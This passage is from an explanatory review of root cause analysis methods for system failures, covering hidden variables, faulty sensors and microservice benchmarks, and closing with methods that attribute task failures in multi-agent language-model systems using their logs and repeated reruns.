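| X₁ | 5, 4 | 5, 0 |
| X₂ | 0, 5 | −11.1, 13.9 |

In the first row, only X₁ remains extreme. In the second, both values are extreme after the calculation, but X₁'s original reading was normal, so X₂ must be the root cause. If X₁ and X₂ affected each other, both readings would usually be abnormal and both variables would stay on the list. Schkoda and Janzing prove that, apart from special cases, the final list contains every root cause, and any other variable on it is a direct cause of a root cause and lies on a loop with that root cause. In one special case, two disturbances exactly cancel, which can hide a root cause.

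The paper reports encouraging results on data from biology and cloud computing. But the restriction to linear relationships is a serious limitation, because a failing computer system may behave very differently from a healthy one.

### Hidden variables

A method cannot identify a root cause that nobody measured. At best, it can find the earliest measured variables that the disturbance reached. Hidden common causes can also mean that several sets of root causes fit the same data.

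*Beyond Conditional Independence* gives an example in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. If the mechanism of X changes during a failure, the relationship between X and Y will usually change too, so Y's mechanism may seem to have changed even if it has not. The data may then not show whether X alone is the root cause or X and Y both are.

A further test can sometimes rule out the possibility that only X's mechanism changed. Suppose X and Y are yes-or-no variables and only X's mechanism changed. For given hidden factors and a given value of X, Y must be the same before and during the failure, so the hidden factors that give X = 1 and Y = 0 before the failure cannot also give X = 1 and Y = 1 during it. The probabilities of these two results therefore can't add up to more than 1. If each has a probability of 0.6, Y's mechanism must have changed as well.

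The proposed method, RCA-DCM, checks many such constraints at once by training neural networks to reproduce both sets of data while allowing only certain mechanisms to change. On a test system called Sock Shop, its first choice was a true root cause 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the best competing method. On another, Online Boutique, the figures were 78% and 71%. In a physical test rig where the true root cause was hidden, it found the exact set of root causes 85% of the time, compared with 73% for the best competing method. The developers ran these tests themselves. The method also needs enough data from the failure to estimate how the variables were distributed during it.

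### Only one failure to learn from

Investigators often have only one failure to study, so methods that compare two distributions are of little use. Investigators can instead fit equations to data from normal operation and apply them to extreme values, but there are few or no observations in that range.

Okati and colleagues note that an anomaly score estimated by counting past cases can't exceed log k, where k is the number of records. With 2,000 records, the maximum is 7.6. If a failure pushes five services beyond anything in the record, all five get the maximum score, so the scores can't be used to rank them against each other.

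Orchard and colleagues reduce the estimation needed by using only each variable's own anomaly score. When the graph is known, older methods search it for an anomalous component with no anomalous direct causes, which requires a cut-off between normal and anomalous. Orchard and colleagues' search needs no cut-off, but its guarantee again covers only a single root cause in a polytree. Schkoda and Janzing also need only one abnormal set of readings, but their method assumes linear relationships.

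### Faulty measurements

An abnormal reading may come from a broken sensor in a healthy system. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) distinguish recording errors from real changes using the fact that only real changes can affect later variables.

Suppose temperature affects pressure, and pressure affects flow. The pressure gauge reads too low for the temperature. If the flow is also low, as it should be at that pressure, the pressure probably did fall. If the flow is normal for the temperature, either the gauge is wrong or two mechanisms failed together and their effects happened to cancel out. Suhr and colleagues favour explanations with fewer failures, so they would suspect the gauge.

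They report that their method matches or beats earlier ones at finding root causes and at separating the two kinds of anomaly, on artificial and real data. But it can't separate them for a variable that affects nothing else in the model, and the outcome under investigation is often such a variable. An investigator would then need another measurement, such as a second sensor or a customer's complaint, to confirm that the failure happened.

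Suhr and colleagues also point out that some errors are unavoidable. When a healthy process can occasionally produce the same readings as a broken one, even the best possible classifier will sometimes report a fault where there was only an unlikely result.

### Benchmarks on computing services

Developers usually test these methods on demonstration systems made of microservices. They introduce a fault, such as an overloaded processor, and check whether the method finds it. Researchers who compare the methods without promoting a new one report less favourable results than the developers do.

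*Root cause analysis for microservice system based on causal inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) compared 21 root cause methods and nine methods for learning causal graphs. No method did best in all situations, and each was inaccurate, slow or sensitive to its settings in some. Good results on artificial data did not reliably carry over to real systems.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that simple rules matched or beat the leading methods on four widely used benchmarks, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. They then introduced 9,152 faults into a more realistic system and kept 1,430 cases, covering 25 types of fault, with a confirmed effect on the service. Eleven leading methods ranked the correct root cause first in only 21% of these cases on average, and the best did so in 37%.

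High scores on small demonstration systems are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform in practice. If the faulty component almost always has the most abnormal reading, a benchmark can't show whether a method found the cause or just the largest anomaly. A harder test would include cases like the tank, where the fault is hard to notice but its effects are large.

### Failures of language model agents

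Several language models working together as agents can also fail, and their logs record what each one did step by step. *Beyond Conditional Independence* mentions such failures as another possible use of root cause analysis. Repeatability is a bigger difficulty here than hidden variables, because running the same agents again from the same point may produce different text and a different result.

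Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to identify both by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving it to narrow the search. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

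*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by having a language model infer the hidden reasons behind a step, propose a minimal correction and predict how the run would have continued. It found the right step in 47% of logs from automatically designed systems, compared with 17% for the earlier approach, and in 29% of logs from hand-designed systems, compared with 12%. These tests used models from 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the percentages are a poor guide to what is possible now.

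The definition of a decisive error assumes that correcting a step either would or would not have led to success. When later steps involve chance, correcting almost any early step might have led to success, but so might running the same step again without correcting it. Better models won't solve this problem, because the result depends on what "would have" means. The first step will often be the decisive error if it means "might have", and there may be no decisive error if it means "certainly would have".

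Engineers can get around this by repeating runs. Suppose they restart a failed run many times just after a suspicious step, and it fails 60% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they correct the step first. The error then accounts for (0.6 − 0.1)/0.6, or 83%, of the risk of failure from that point. A single successful rerun after the correction would be much weaker evidence, because 40% of the uncorrected runs also succeed. Saved random seeds would let engineers repeat the original run exactly, but once a correction changes the text, the result depends on how they reuse the random numbers.

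Repeated runs also require engineers to restore the agents' environment to its earlier state. That is easy for a calculation in a sandbox, but not for an agent that has sent an email or changed a live database. In those cases the engineers have only the log and must rely on a model to estimate what would have happened otherwise, as a doctor must with a single patient who recovered.
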